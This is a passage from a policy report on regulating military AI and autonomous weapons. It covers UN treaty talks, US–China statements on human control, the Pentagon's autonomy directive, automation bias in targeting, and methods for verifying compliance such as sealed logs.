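The change to "elaborate" matters less than campaigners suggested when they treated it as a defeat. In 2019 Russia sponsored a General Assembly resolution that told a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the Assembly adopted that convention in 2024. Unlike the experts in Geneva, the cybercrime committee knew from the start that it was writing a treaty and could settle disputes by a vote. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the Geneva outcome a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could see the glass as half full or half empty,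 according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

China's position is less clear. In 2018 it told the experts that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous weapons, though not on developing them, and it defines such weapons narrowly. JURIST and Løvold blame the United States and Russia, not China, for the weak outcome in November. Beijing may have been willing to accept a stronger one. It may also have found it convenient that others objected first, since it could support a treaty with little risk if it expected Russia to block it.

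### The case for a binding treaty

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which has a formal role in promoting the law of armed conflict, told the UN Secretary-General in a submission that existing law already applies to autonomous weapons, since it forbids indiscriminate weapons and limits how armies use all others. But that law relies on people, who must judge for each attack whether the target is military and whether the expected harm to civilians would be excessive. Someone who launches an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when, and so can't fully make either judgment.

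The ICRC wants a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict all others, a two-tier approach that many governments also support. ICRC (2026) proposes banning weapons whose effects people can't sufficiently understand or predict, and those that target people directly. For the rest, it proposes limits on the types of target, how long and over what area a weapon operates, and how much force it uses. Armies could use these weapons only where no civilians were present, and a person would have to be able to supervise them and step in.

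The Molniya drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia shows how the tiers would work. According to the Ukrainian account, its software was looking for propane tanks, so the ban on targeting people would not cover it. Unless its behaviour was too unpredictable, it would fall into the restricted tier, where it would break at least two conditions, because there were civilians at the gas station and the drone had no antenna through which anyone could have called it off. If its software had looked for human shapes, the drone would be illegal everywhere. A ship's gun that automatically shoots down incoming missiles at sea could remain legal, as long as the crew supervised it and could switch it off.

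A Russian lawyer could fairly argue that attacking a civilian gas station, if that is what happened, was already illegal, and that a new treaty wouldn't have saved anyone in this attack. But prosecutors would have to establish what the operator expected the drone to do after launch, and the operator could blame the software. Under the ICRC's rules, sending that drone to a place with civilians would be a violation whatever the software did next. This is probably the best legal argument for a treaty, because prosecutors would have to prove a few facts about the weapon and the place instead of the operator's state of mind.

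Supporters also have a commercial argument. ICRC (2026) says that clear rules would help developers avoid costly redesigns and legal risk. For example, a company building a drone for export would know in advance that it needed an off switch.

Timing also matters to campaigners. Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reported that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, had asked governments that year to finish negotiating a treaty by 2026. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reported that they repeated the call for a treaty in August 2026. Armies that have already bought thousands of a weapon and trained with it will be much less willing to give it up.

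The usual objection to a treaty is that it would change little without the main military powers. JURIST cites a Stop Killer Robots count of 98 states that support a binding agreement or are open to negotiating one. However, none of the seven states that led the push in Geneva is a major military power, and the United States and Russia both oppose an agreement. If the other governments signed a ban, it would not apply to Russia's use of its Molniya drone.

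Yang (2026) reports in *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* that Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, also thinks a global convention on military AI is unrealistic in the current climate. But Geiss said countries broadly agree that humanitarian law applies, that humans must keep control over force, and that AI should be kept out of nuclear command. He suggested that the United States and China discuss a moratorium on crossing certain technical thresholds, which scientists would define. At the same event, Zhou Bo, a retired Chinese senior colonel, said the two countries should lead the rule-making instead of waiting for Europe. His government, however, officially wants the UN to lead.

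### Blinding lasers, landmines and the arms trade

Campaigners respond that treaties have changed how armies behave even when great powers opposed them. A workshop at a 2022 Red Cross and Red Crescent meeting discussed ways around the deadlock in Geneva and gave the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions as examples (RCRC Conference, 2022). The CCW has also had a success.

In October 1995 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted a protocol banning laser weapons designed to blind people permanently. The Pentagon had been developing several laser systems that could damage eyes, and a Chinese state company had advertised a blinding laser at an arms fair that year. China joined the protocol in 1998 and the United States in 2009.

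The ban on blinding lasers worked partly because it was narrow. Armies could still use lasers to measure distance, guide bombs, damage sensors and temporarily dazzle people. No army yet relied on blinding weapons. Few generals thought they needed to blind enemy soldiers to win a war, and all of them had their own soldiers to protect.

A ban on autonomous weapons that target people could be worded much like the laser protocol, but armies would give up much more. Drones already attack infantry in Ukraine every day, and because jamming can cut a drone's link to its operator, both sides have a strong reason to let software complete the attack. A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons is closer to the laser protocol because, as far as anyone knows, no government plans to let AI do this, and every government would suffer if another one did.

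Governments tried both approaches with landmines within two years. In 1996 the CCW's members tightened their rules on mines by consensus. Armies could still use anti-personnel mines, but the mines had to be detectable, and those outside marked and guarded areas had to disarm themselves after a time. The United States, China and Russia all accepted these rules. Canada and other governments thought the rules were far too weak, so they negotiated a complete ban outside the CCW, which countries signed in Ottawa in 1997. The three powers have never joined the ban.

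Members of the Ottawa treaty still destroyed tens of millions of mines, and the legal trade in them almost disappeared. Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to about 3,500 in 2013, although clearance programmes and the end of some wars also contributed. The United States did not join, but it used almost no anti-personnel mines for many years. A treaty can therefore influence countries that refuse to sign it, because their allies sign and their own soldiers don't want to be seen using a weapon most of the world has banned.

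That influence has weakened. In November 2024 Washington agreed to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which is a member of the treaty. Then Finland, Poland and the Baltic states decided to leave, largely because they might have to fight Russia, which had never accepted the ban. Casualties had also risen well above the 2013 level. A ban on autonomous weapons without Russia would put the same countries in the same position, probably sooner, because drones matter more than mines in a modern war. This is the strongest reason to doubt that Russia's neighbors would stay in a treaty that Russia had not joined.

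The Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, is a more encouraging precedent for bringing in China. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked it at a conference that worked by consensus. Its supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it a few days later by 154 votes to 3. China abstained but joined in 2020. The United States voted for the treaty and signed it, but the Trump administration announced in 2019 that it would not ratify. China may have welcomed the contrast with the United States, but it did accept binding rules that it had not supported at first.

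Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons could try the same thing if the experts fail in 2028. This would remove Russia's veto and suit China's stated preference for the UN better than a meeting of like-minded states would. The United States would probably refuse to join, and many NATO members would then have to choose between the treaty and the weapons their most important ally is building.

### What has moved Washington and Beijing

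Neither voluntary declarations nor treaty talks have persuaded the United States or China to give up an AI weapon it wanted. At the summits, China endorsed a general text in 2023 and the United States endorsed two, but neither government has gone further since. Washington's largest shift, from supporting such texts to opposing them, followed a change of president, and no summit or UN committee caused or has reversed it.

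The UN has moved China and the United States a little on procedure. China apparently voted for talks on military AI. The United States voted against negotiating on autonomous weapons in October, but three weeks later it chose not to block a weaker mandate, which the Geneva conference adopted by consensus. This is a small concession, but it means that American, Chinese and Russian diplomats will have to respond to the same draft for two years, which no REAIM summit has achieved.

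The leaders have moved further on substance in their own talks, in Lima on nuclear weapons and, by Bessent's account, in Shenzhen on human involvement in major military decisions. Multilateral work may have helped with the Lima agreement, since the Seoul Blueprint included a similar sentence two months earlier.

If all three powers accept binding rules in 2028, the rules will probably be a narrow ban on something none of them plans to use, like the laser protocol. The ICRC's restrictions on ordinary autonomous weapons would require them to give up much more, and the United States and Russia have already removed a milder version from the draft.

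## Whether both sides mean the same thing by human control

Xi has discussed human control of AI with American presidents at three meetings since November 2024, and the two governments have come closer to agreeing on it than on any other part of military AI. The subject has widened from nuclear weapons to military decisions in general, but what they agreed to has become less clear.

### Lima, Washington and Shenzhen

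In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House wording that Lonergan quotes. Beijing published nearly the same sentence. Colin Kahl said in the Brookings Institution webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (transcript, 2025) that American and Chinese experts in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue had agreed on keeping humans in control of nuclear launches before the presidents endorsed the principle.

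The Lima sentence covers only the decision, not the warning systems that inform it. In his 2022 nuclear policy, Biden went further and promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to "informing" or carrying out the president's decision.

When Trump and Xi met at the White House on 24 September 2026, Xi said that "AI must be kept under human control", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). Lonergan hears an echo of Lima in this, but the similarity is slight. Xi did not mention weapons, and the ministry reported the sentence as his view, not as something the two leaders agreed. Lonergan also notes that Beijing worries that AI could threaten the Communist Party's rule as well as international security. "Human control" could therefore partly mean the Party's control over the output Chinese users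 get from Chinese models, which is a separate issue from control over weapons.

The third meeting was in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Scott Bessent said on television that the leaders had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions, and called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. The Chinese summary, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone, 2026), does not confirm this. In it, Xi said the two countries should "ensure that AI is always under human control", and Trump listed "super intelligence" after farm products and energy as a field for cooperation. The paragraph on what both sides agreed covers a future action plan for the relationship but does not mention AI.

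The leaders may well have agreed to what Bessent described, since official summaries leave things out and the Chinese summary doesn't contradict him. But in 2024 both governments put their agreement in writing, while this time only the US has described one, in an interview. No Chinese response to his account appears to be public.

### "Any military decisions" or "major military actions"

Bessent also described the agreement in more than one way. According to AsiaOne, he said that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" (SI is the administration's abbreviation for super intelligence) and, in the same sentence, that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". A little later he said that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

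If the agreement requires human involvement in any military decision, someone has to take part in choosing each of the 13,000 targets that American forces struck with Maven's help in the war with Iran. If it covers only the launch of a major operation, the president's order to start the war would satisfy it, and software could choose every target after that. The Russian drone strike that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia would probably violate the broad version, because the drone's software chose the final target, but not the narrow one, because a strike by a single drone is not a major military operation.

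Neither version is very workable. Taken literally, "any military decisions" would include a program's decision to reorder spare parts. "Major" has no definition, and the two governments would have good reason to define it differently. A country that attacked one radar station might consider the attack minor, while the country that lost its warning of a missile attack might consider it major.

"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control". A junior officer who watches a screen while the software works is involved but not in control. Bessent's first phrase implies that the AI makes the decision and the human only takes part in it. He was speaking off the cuff, so it would be unfair to hold him to his exact wording, but his remarks are the most detailed public account of the agreement. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side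 has explained how the agreement will work.

### The American directive

The armed forces have had to be more precise about human control than the presidents, because engineers need to know what to build. Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, issued the main American rule, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026), and the Pentagon revised it in January 2023.

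The Pentagon's directive requires that a weapon's design let the people in charge of it exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not use the phrase "human control" for this requirement. In 2018 American diplomats told the UN experts in Geneva that "appropriate" was a flexible word because no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. They wrote that human judgment could consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and did not require a person to operate it by hand.

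The directive makes autonomous weapons harder to field, but it does not ban them, although people often assume it does. If a weapon cannot finish its attack within the period and area its commander intended, it must stop or get further instructions from an operator. A group of senior officials must also approve most new autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, though the deputy secretary can waive this review when the military need is urgent. The Pentagon has said little about which weapons have gone through the review, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), so it is hard to judge how strictly it has applied these rules.

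The directive's current status is uncertain. On 5 June 2026 Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days (by 3 September) and review it every year after that. As of early December, no new version appears to be public. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal (2026), he wanted the reviews to ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command. A weapon can meet that standard without anyone approving its targets, as long as someone with the authority to send it did so.

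Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator and former Marine, worried that a rushed revision would weaken the rules. In a letter to Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the new version would prevent American troops from being attacked by their own weapons, including when decision-support systems recommend the targets. He also warned that an enemy could trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing civilians in an allied country so that the ally would close its bases to American forces.

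A Senate defence bill would forbid the armed forces to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but does not describe what that judgment would involve, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The bill is more definite about nuclear weapons, and would forbid the use of AI to decide whether to launch one.

### NATO's wording and China's five features

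NATO's principles don't mention human control either. The closest they come is calling for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and, under governability, "appropriate human-machine interaction" and a way to switch a system off. They are less demanding than the American directive because they include no limits on time or area and no review by senior officials. NATO wrote them for every kind of AI, so they could hardly have been specific about weapons.

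Some allies have gone further on their own. Britain has said since 2022 that it opposes weapons without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement". France rejects what it calls fully autonomous weapons but has kept the option of partially autonomous ones, which follow rules of engagement that a commander sets. China would therefore hear different definitions of human control from different NATO members.

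China instead described the weapon it would not accept. In 2018 it gave the UN experts a list of five features, which it used again in its 2022 working paper to describe what it called "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. Such a weapon is lethal. It operates without human intervention or control throughout its task. Nobody can stop it once it has started. It kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets. It also learns by itself, so that its abilities grow beyond what people expected.

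Chinese diplomats wrote that unacceptable weapons "include but are not limited to" these features, which leaves unclear whether a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable. Many Western analysts think it must. If they are right, China's ban would cover almost nothing, because no commander wants a weapon that can't be stopped and kills indiscriminately. Such a weapon would be about as dangerous to the army that launched it as to the enemy, and using it would already be illegal under humanitarian law.

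The 2022 paper also described *acceptable* autonomous weapons, which may be highly autonomous as long as people can suspend them at any time. The American directive and NATO's principle both allow a weapon to end its own attack, so neither requires that a person always be able to intervene. China's paper therefore sets the strictest standard of the three for acceptable weapons, although its ban is the weakest. Beijing has not explained what should happen to weapons that are neither banned nor acceptable under the paper.

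### A ship's gun and a searching drone

Some warships have an automatic gun as their last defence against missiles. The American navy's version, Phalanx, has been in service since 1980, and China has similar guns. Once the crew switches the gun to automatic mode, its radar detects fast objects approaching the ship and the gun fires at them without further human approval. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers the last 1,500 metres in five seconds, so a sailor who had to approve each shot would often be too late.

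All three definitions permit this gun. It is an autonomous weapon under the American directive, but it doesn't need the senior review, because operators supervise it and it defends a crewed ship against objects, not people. NATO's principles would require a way to turn it off and a named officer who is accountable for turning it on. It has at most one or two of the five features on China's list, because the crew can stop it, it doesn't learn, and it fires only at things that behave like missiles.

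The gun can still fire at the wrong target. In February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Phalanx on the American frigate *Jarrett* was in automatic mode when the nearby battleship *Missouri* launched a cloud of metal strips to confuse an Iraqi missile. The gun fired at the cloud, and a few rounds hit the battleship, though nobody died. Few people conclude from this that the gun should be illegal, because it works for short periods in a place its crew can see, and the alternative may be losing the ship.

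Suppose an army launches a drone to search an area of 100 square kilometres for half an hour and attack any air-defence launcher it recognises. A similar weapon, Israel's Harpy drone, dates from around 1990. It looks for radar signals and dives at their source. Israel sold some to China in the 1990s, so for about thirty years China has owned a weapon that fits the American definition of an autonomous weapon.

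The American directive permits the searching drone if it passes the review. The commander exercises human judgment by choosing the area, the half hour and the type of target, but may never see the launcher the drone destroys. NATO's principles also permit the drone if the army has tested it for this use, somebody is responsible for it, and it can break off an attack, with or without an operator.

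Under China's definitions, whether the drone is acceptable depends on its radio link. It is probably acceptable while an operator can still call it off. If the enemy jams the link, nobody can suspend it, so it no longer meets China's description of an acceptable weapon. But it still attacks only launchers and doesn't learn, so it isn't unacceptable either if a weapon must have all five features to count as unacceptable. China could close this gap between the two categories by requiring drones to abandon an attack when they lose contact, but armies want autonomous drones largely because they keep working when that happens.

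Neither of Bessent's versions settles the case. A human is involved in launching the drone, which may satisfy either version, but it may not be enough if destroying each launcher counts as a separate military decision.

It seems that the United States, NATO and China could all sign a sentence requiring human control without giving up either weapon. China might have the most trouble complying if it took its own demand for suspension seriously.

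### Why a person who approves may have little control

Human control seems easy to establish when a targeting program only makes recommendations, because a person has to approve each attack. The directive applies to weapon systems, and software such as Maven doesn't fire anything. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that this distinction between weapons and software is out of date, and that the Pentagon should treat the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) recommends updating the existing definitions instead.

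Recommendations are a concern because of automation bias, the habit of agreeing with the machine. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published one of the best-known experiments on it in 1999. They asked 80 students to do simulated flight tasks, such as watching gauges and responding when a reading went out of range. Half had a computer that alerted them when something needed attention. The researchers told everyone that the gauges were always right and that the computer was very reliable but not perfect.

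When the computer failed to raise an alarm, students using it caught only 59% of the events, while students without a computer caught 97% of the same events. Students using the computer also followed its wrong recommendations about 65% of the time, although the gauges in front of them showed that the recommendations were wrong.

If officers behaved like these students, they would approve most of a targeting program's mistakes. If the program proposed 100 targets and ten were wrong, officers who accepted 65% of the mistakes would let six or seven through, and a person would have approved every strike.

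Students in a simulator have less at stake than officers, and the experiment is old. But experience alone doesn't seem to solve the problem. In 1998 Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator. When the warning system reported an engine fire, the pilots shut the engine down, even though the other instruments showed it was normal. Afterwards about two-thirds of them remembered seeing other signs of fire, which had not been there. An inquiry that relied on an officer's memory of why a target looked right could be misled in the same way.

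In 2024, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn published a much larger experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States and China. Participants decided whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI tended to distrust it. Those who knew a little trusted it too much, and the effect levelled off among people who knew more. This suggests that armies can reduce the bias with training, but a short course might make it worse by teaching sceptics just enough to trust AI too much.

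Responsibility also helps, at least in the laboratory. In another experiment by Skitka and colleagues, students made fewer mistakes with the computer when they were told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This supports NATO's principle of clear human responsibility better than most of the usual arguments for it. However, the responsibility has to be for accuracy, because an officer who expects to answer for falling behind schedule has a reason to approve faster.

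Evidence from war is less tidy but supports the same conclusion. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado aircraft, killing both crew members. The software had classified the Tornado as a missile attacking the battery, and the operators, who had about a minute to decide, accepted that classification. Ten days later another Patriot killed an American pilot. A Pentagon advisory board concluded in 2005 that the system was largely automatic and that the army had trained its operators to trust the software.

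*+972 Magazine*, an Israeli publication, reported in April 2024 that officers in Gaza had spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a program called Lavender marked as a militant, often checking only that the target was a man. Its sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said the army knew the program was wrong about 10% of the time. The Israeli military disputed the account and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. If the report is right, one officer could approve 180 targets in an hour. Spending ten minutes on each would take 30 hours, so a commander in a war would probably choose the faster pace.

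Officers may make more mistakes without these systems than with them, and if so an army should probably use the software. But the accuracy would then come from the software, and the officer's approval would add little. A government that promises human control ought to mean more than a signature, so it would need to say how much time the reviewer has, what evidence the reviewer can see besides the recommendation, and how often reviewers reject recommendations. None of the three definitions covers these points.

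### Whether to leave the term vague

The leaders have good reasons not to define human control yet. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States "acknowledged" the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China without saying it agreed. The two governments have argued about that word ever since, but it let them begin a relationship that a precise text would probably have prevented.

Technical definitions also go out of date quickly. Trump wants the Pentagon to review its own directive every year because AI changes so fast, so a definition that took Washington and Beijing three years to negotiate might describe weapons that neither still builds. Negotiations could easily take that long. The Brookings–Tsinghua experts noticed early on that they lacked shared definitions of basic AI terms, and their joint glossary came out in August 2024, almost five years after their first meeting,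 even though they had no weapons to protect.

Chris Meserole, who helped start that dialogue, told the Brookings webinar that useful norms on nuclear weapons began between two powers and then spread to other countries. A vague sentence on human control might spread the same way. It allows officials on both sides to discuss the subject, and an officer who wants to slow down a badly tested weapon can quote the president.

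If the two sides define human control differently, each can believe that it is complying and the other is cheating. Xi's 2015 statement about not militarising islands in the South China Sea had this effect because the two governments understood "militarise" differently, and it probably damaged trust more than saying nothing would have. If an American drone that had lost its radio link destroyed a Chinese launcher, Washington could correctly say, by its own definition, that a commander had exercised appropriate judgment by choosing the area. Beijing could answer, also correctly by its own definition, that nobody controlled the drone because nobody could stop it.

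Vague terms also favour whoever can redefine them. "Appropriate" means whatever the current American directive allows, and the Pentagon can revise that directive without China's consent. China has similar freedom as long as it is unclear whether a weapon must have all five features in the Chinese definition to be covered by it. Dong Ting, a Tsinghua researcher who joined the dialogue's group on terminology in 2023, told the same webinar that experts agreed they had to manage the risks of AI but kept getting stuck on which risks they meant.

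Leaving "control" vague was reasonable in Lima. As far as anyone knows, neither government planned to let AI launch nuclear weapons, so little depended on the exact meaning. Vagueness is a worse idea for ordinary weapons, because both armies are already building systems that one definition allows and another might not. Engineers can't build human control into a machine until someone decides what it means, though the Washington Examiner opinion article *Trump's AI mandate* argued around the time of the Pentagon's deadline that building it in matters more than defining the machines.

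The governments could start by exchanging answers about particular weapons instead of negotiating a definition, perhaps in the AI dialogue they announced in September. They would probably agree quickly about the ship's gun. It would be much harder to agree about a drone that has lost its radio link, but that is the case where American and Chinese officers have the most reason to ask each other what their drones will do.

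## Whether compliance could be checked

A Chinese officer who is told what an American drone will do when it loses its radio link still has to decide whether to believe it. Inspectors could examine a missile to check a claim about it, but examining software may do little to show whether a claim is true. Some rules about military AI are still much easier to check than others.

### Inspecting a missile and inspecting a program

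Under New START, Washington and Moscow exchanged lists of their long-range missiles and bombers every six months, with a location and an identifying number for each. Each side could send inspectors up to 18 times a year, at 32 hours' notice. The team named the base it wanted to see only after landing, and the host then had an hour to stop moving missiles at that base. Officers at the base said how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The host's crew opened the missile's nose, with covers over the warheads to hide their design, and the inspectors counted the warheads to check the declared number.

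Counting weapons was not always enough to check compliance with a treaty. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), who work at an American national laboratory, give an example in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*. The 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. The SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 only one, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons coming from the missile. Any trained expert could repeat that measurement and get the same answer. Fujimoto and Benz say there is no equivalent for AI.

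Nuclear inspections have a fairly good record. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, reviewed three kinds of nuclear agreement and found that the strongest checking system of each kind had no known major failure. Weaker, earlier systems did fail. Inspectors in Iraq concentrated on the sites the government had declared, and the country came close to building a bomb. Even good procedures depend on governments continuing to cooperate. New START's inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed.

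If a rule barred drones from choosing their own targets, an inspector could learn almost nothing about compliance from a drone's exterior. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, note that a "smart" bomb can look the same as a "dumb" one. The inspector could ask to read the software, but the army might refuse, because anyone who knows how the program recognises a missile launcher also knows how to disguise one. If the army agreed, the inspector would find a neural network, which consists of millions of numbers that even its developers can't interpret reliably. And if the inspector were satisfied, the army could still load a different program onto all its drones that night.

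Destroying a banned program would achieve little, since a copy fits on a memory stick. The part of the program that recognises vehicles may also be a civilian product that traffic engineers use to count cars. Jürgen Altmann, a German physicist who has worked on disarmament since 1985, concludes that it is "virtually impossible" to confirm in advance that an armed drone can't attack by itself (Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*).

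Every inspection also reveals something the inspected country would rather keep secret. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) describes a trade-off between transparency and security in any agreement with monitoring, and says that it is worse in some cases than in others. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) cite the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe on two features of a technology that make it worse, both of which AI has. If military and civilian versions of the technology look alike, inspectors have to see more to tell them apart. If it is used throughout a country's economy and armed forces, inspectors will see more than they need to.

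### Ability, testing and use

To check whether a rival is complying, a government may need to find out what a weapon can do, how the army tested it, or what happened in a particular attack, depending on the standard. A ban on weapons that can select targets concerns what the weapons can do. NATO's reliability principle largely concerns testing, and the agreement Bessent described after Shenzhen, that humans should take part in military decisions, concerns how weapons are used.

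Checks of what a drone can do, how it performed in tests and how it was used can have different results. A drone may be able to choose targets but not have done so in combat. It may also have passed every test before an officer sent it somewhere it should not have been used.

How an army uses an AI-enabled weapon is easier to check than what the weapon's software can do, because an attack happens at a definite time and place and leaves evidence. Sceptics often treat the difficulty of checking the software's abilities as decisive. The American commission on AI that Eric Schmidt chaired wrote, in a passage Altmann quotes, that arms control for AI-enabled weapons was "currently technically unverifiable". That is close to the truth about the software's abilities, but less true of how an army uses the weapon.

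### What observers can see

The simplest method is to observe weapons from the outside. Scharre and Lamberth suggest rules about features that are easy to see and hard to change, such as size, range or payload. If governments feared swarms of small autonomous drones that target people, they could ban all small armed drones, including remotely controlled ones. Cold War negotiators did something similar when they limited whole classes of missile because nobody could easily tell which ones had nuclear warheads. Checking such a rule would expose hardly any secrets. But the rule would also ban weapons that nobody objected to, and Altmann thinks it is too late for a general ban on armed drones because too many countries own them.

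Rules can also cover behaviour. Scharre and Lamberth mention rules for how autonomous vessels should act near other ships, which could have helped the captain in the frigate scenario. The other side can check compliance with its own radar and cameras, so the owner doesn't have to show anyone its code. But a vessel can behave well for years and then receive an update that changes its behaviour on the first day of a war. A navy can learn from observation how its rival's vessels behave now, which is most of what it needs to avoid accidents but not much help in planning for a war.

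Larger-scale cheating might be detectable. An army that wants to rely on autonomous weapons has to practise with them, and Gubrud and Altmann (2013) argue in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* that it would have trouble hiding large trials. Altmann adds two signs that observers could look for in combat. Drones might react faster than a person could, or a swarm might split into more independent groups than any plausible number of operators could direct. Either sign would be a reason for suspicion but would not prove cheating. An army could avoid both by adding a delay or keeping its swarms simple, though this would make the weapons less useful.

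*AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), a report for Georgetown's CSET, proposes a way to inspect a drone without examining all of it. Engineers would separate the system that fires the weapon from navigation, sensors and other systems. Inspectors would examine only the firing system and the narrow gateway through which it receives orders. If an order to fire can come from a part they can't see, they assume that AI might have sent it. If it can come only from a human operator's controls, the drone passes inspection.

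This would protect most of the drone's secrets, and the gateway's code could be short enough for a person to understand. But current weapons are not built this way, as Mittelsteadt acknowledges, so armies would have to redesign them. The gateway would also give hackers an obvious thing to attack. And the method can't distinguish an operator who studies the target from one who presses the button whenever the software suggests it.

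Mittelsteadt also suggests that inspectors look for specialised AI chips, which would take minutes. This works better for large aircraft than for small drones, which can run simple AI on ordinary processors. Alternatively, a sensor attached to the system could record the faint radio emissions a computer gives off as it runs, and raise an alarm if the pattern changes. In Pentagon-funded research, a similar technique detected malicious software more than 99% of the time. But jammers, power lines and ageing circuits can also change the pattern, and military drones encounter all three.

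### Witnessed tests and legal reviews

If the two navies agreed that autonomous vessels must stop after a collision, each could invite the other to watch a trial. The visitors would learn whether the vessel stops, but also how close it gets to an obstacle before its sensors detect it, which its owner might prefer to keep secret. Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania research centre, points out in a November 2026 paper that some of the standards for testing the technology are already public because private companies developed much of it, so negotiators could refer to them without opening a classified programme.

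A trial is weaker evidence of compliance than it seems. If a vessel stops correctly in all of 30 witnessed collisions, the visitors can be 95% confident only that it fails less than about 10% of the time. Getting that figure below 1% would take roughly 300 collisions without a failure, which few navies would pay for. The host can also choose calm water and prepare special software for the day.

Inspectors could take a digital fingerprint of the software during the trial, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program, and compare it with the fingerprint of the software on a vessel at sea a year later. But militaries have good reasons to update software often, and a spelling correction changes the code as completely as a new way of choosing targets does. Inspectors would know only that something had changed, so they would have to repeat the trial after every update or accept the owner's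 word that the change was harmless.

Governments could also exchange their legal reviews of new weapons. A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires countries that have joined it to check whether each new weapon would be lawful. China has joined, and the United States, which hasn't, reviews weapons under its own policy. Neither country has to share the results. A good review would reveal what the weapon is for, the conditions lawyers imposed and perhaps its error rates. An enemy would want the same facts, so a government would probably remove the most useful pages before sharing it. A dishonest government could also write a separate review for foreign readers.

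A legal review also describes the weapon only as it was when the lawyers examined it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes registering the state of a system's software together with its review, so that a later change shows up at the next check. The proposal is meant for a country supervising its own forces, but two rivals could adapt it by exchanging only the reviewed software's digital fingerprint and a one-page summary of the lawyers' conditions. After an accident, a government would then find it harder to claim that its lawyers had approved a version they never saw, although the exchange would not show that the review was any good.

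### A sealed log, opened after an incident

Gubrud and Altmann proposed checking after an attack whether a person had controlled it, instead of trying to prove what the weapon can do. Armed forces already make most of the records this would require.

The method depends on a hash function, a public calculation that turns a file of any length into a short code. In Mittelsteadt's example, a standard function turns the nearly 40,000 words of the Book of Genesis into 64 characters. Changing one comma would produce a completely different code. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the text, and nobody has found a practical way to write a different text that produces the same code.

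Suppose an American drone destroys a launcher at 14:03. The operator's console has stored what was on the screen, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander. A device attached to the console calculates a fingerprint of this record and stores it with the time. Gubrud and Altmann call it a "glass box", because everyone knows how its hardware and software work. The console also sends the fingerprint to a second glass box on the drone, which separately records when the weapon fired, because the command can only have caused the shot if it came first.

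An international organisation collects the fingerprints on regular visits or over a secure link, while the United States keeps the record itself. Months later, when the details no longer matter for the fighting, China alleges that the drone acted alone. The organisation asks for the record and runs it through the same function. If the new fingerprint matches the one it already holds, nobody has altered the record since the device sealed it, because removing even a single frame of video would change the fingerprint.

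Altmann writes that this would ensure that the information is "correct and complete", but a fingerprint shows only that the record hasn't changed since the device sealed it, not that everything relevant went into it. An army could feed false video to the console before the device seals the record, or use a drone that has no glass box.

Some of these problems have partial remedies. If the devices numbered every record, a break in the numbering would reveal a missing one. The second box could show a shot with no matching command. Gubrud and Altmann would require armies to register every remotely operated weapon, which is sensible but brings back the problem inspectors had in Iraq. Inspectors can check only the weapons on the list, so a government that wants to cheat will use an unlisted one.

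The scheme reveals much less than opening the software would. Gubrud and Altmann say that anyone who stole the collected fingerprints would have only "strings of gibberish". This is slightly too optimistic, because the fingerprints come with times, which would show how often a unit attacks and when it rests. The organisation could reduce the risk by collecting the fingerprints less often, but then an army would have longer to interfere with the devices.

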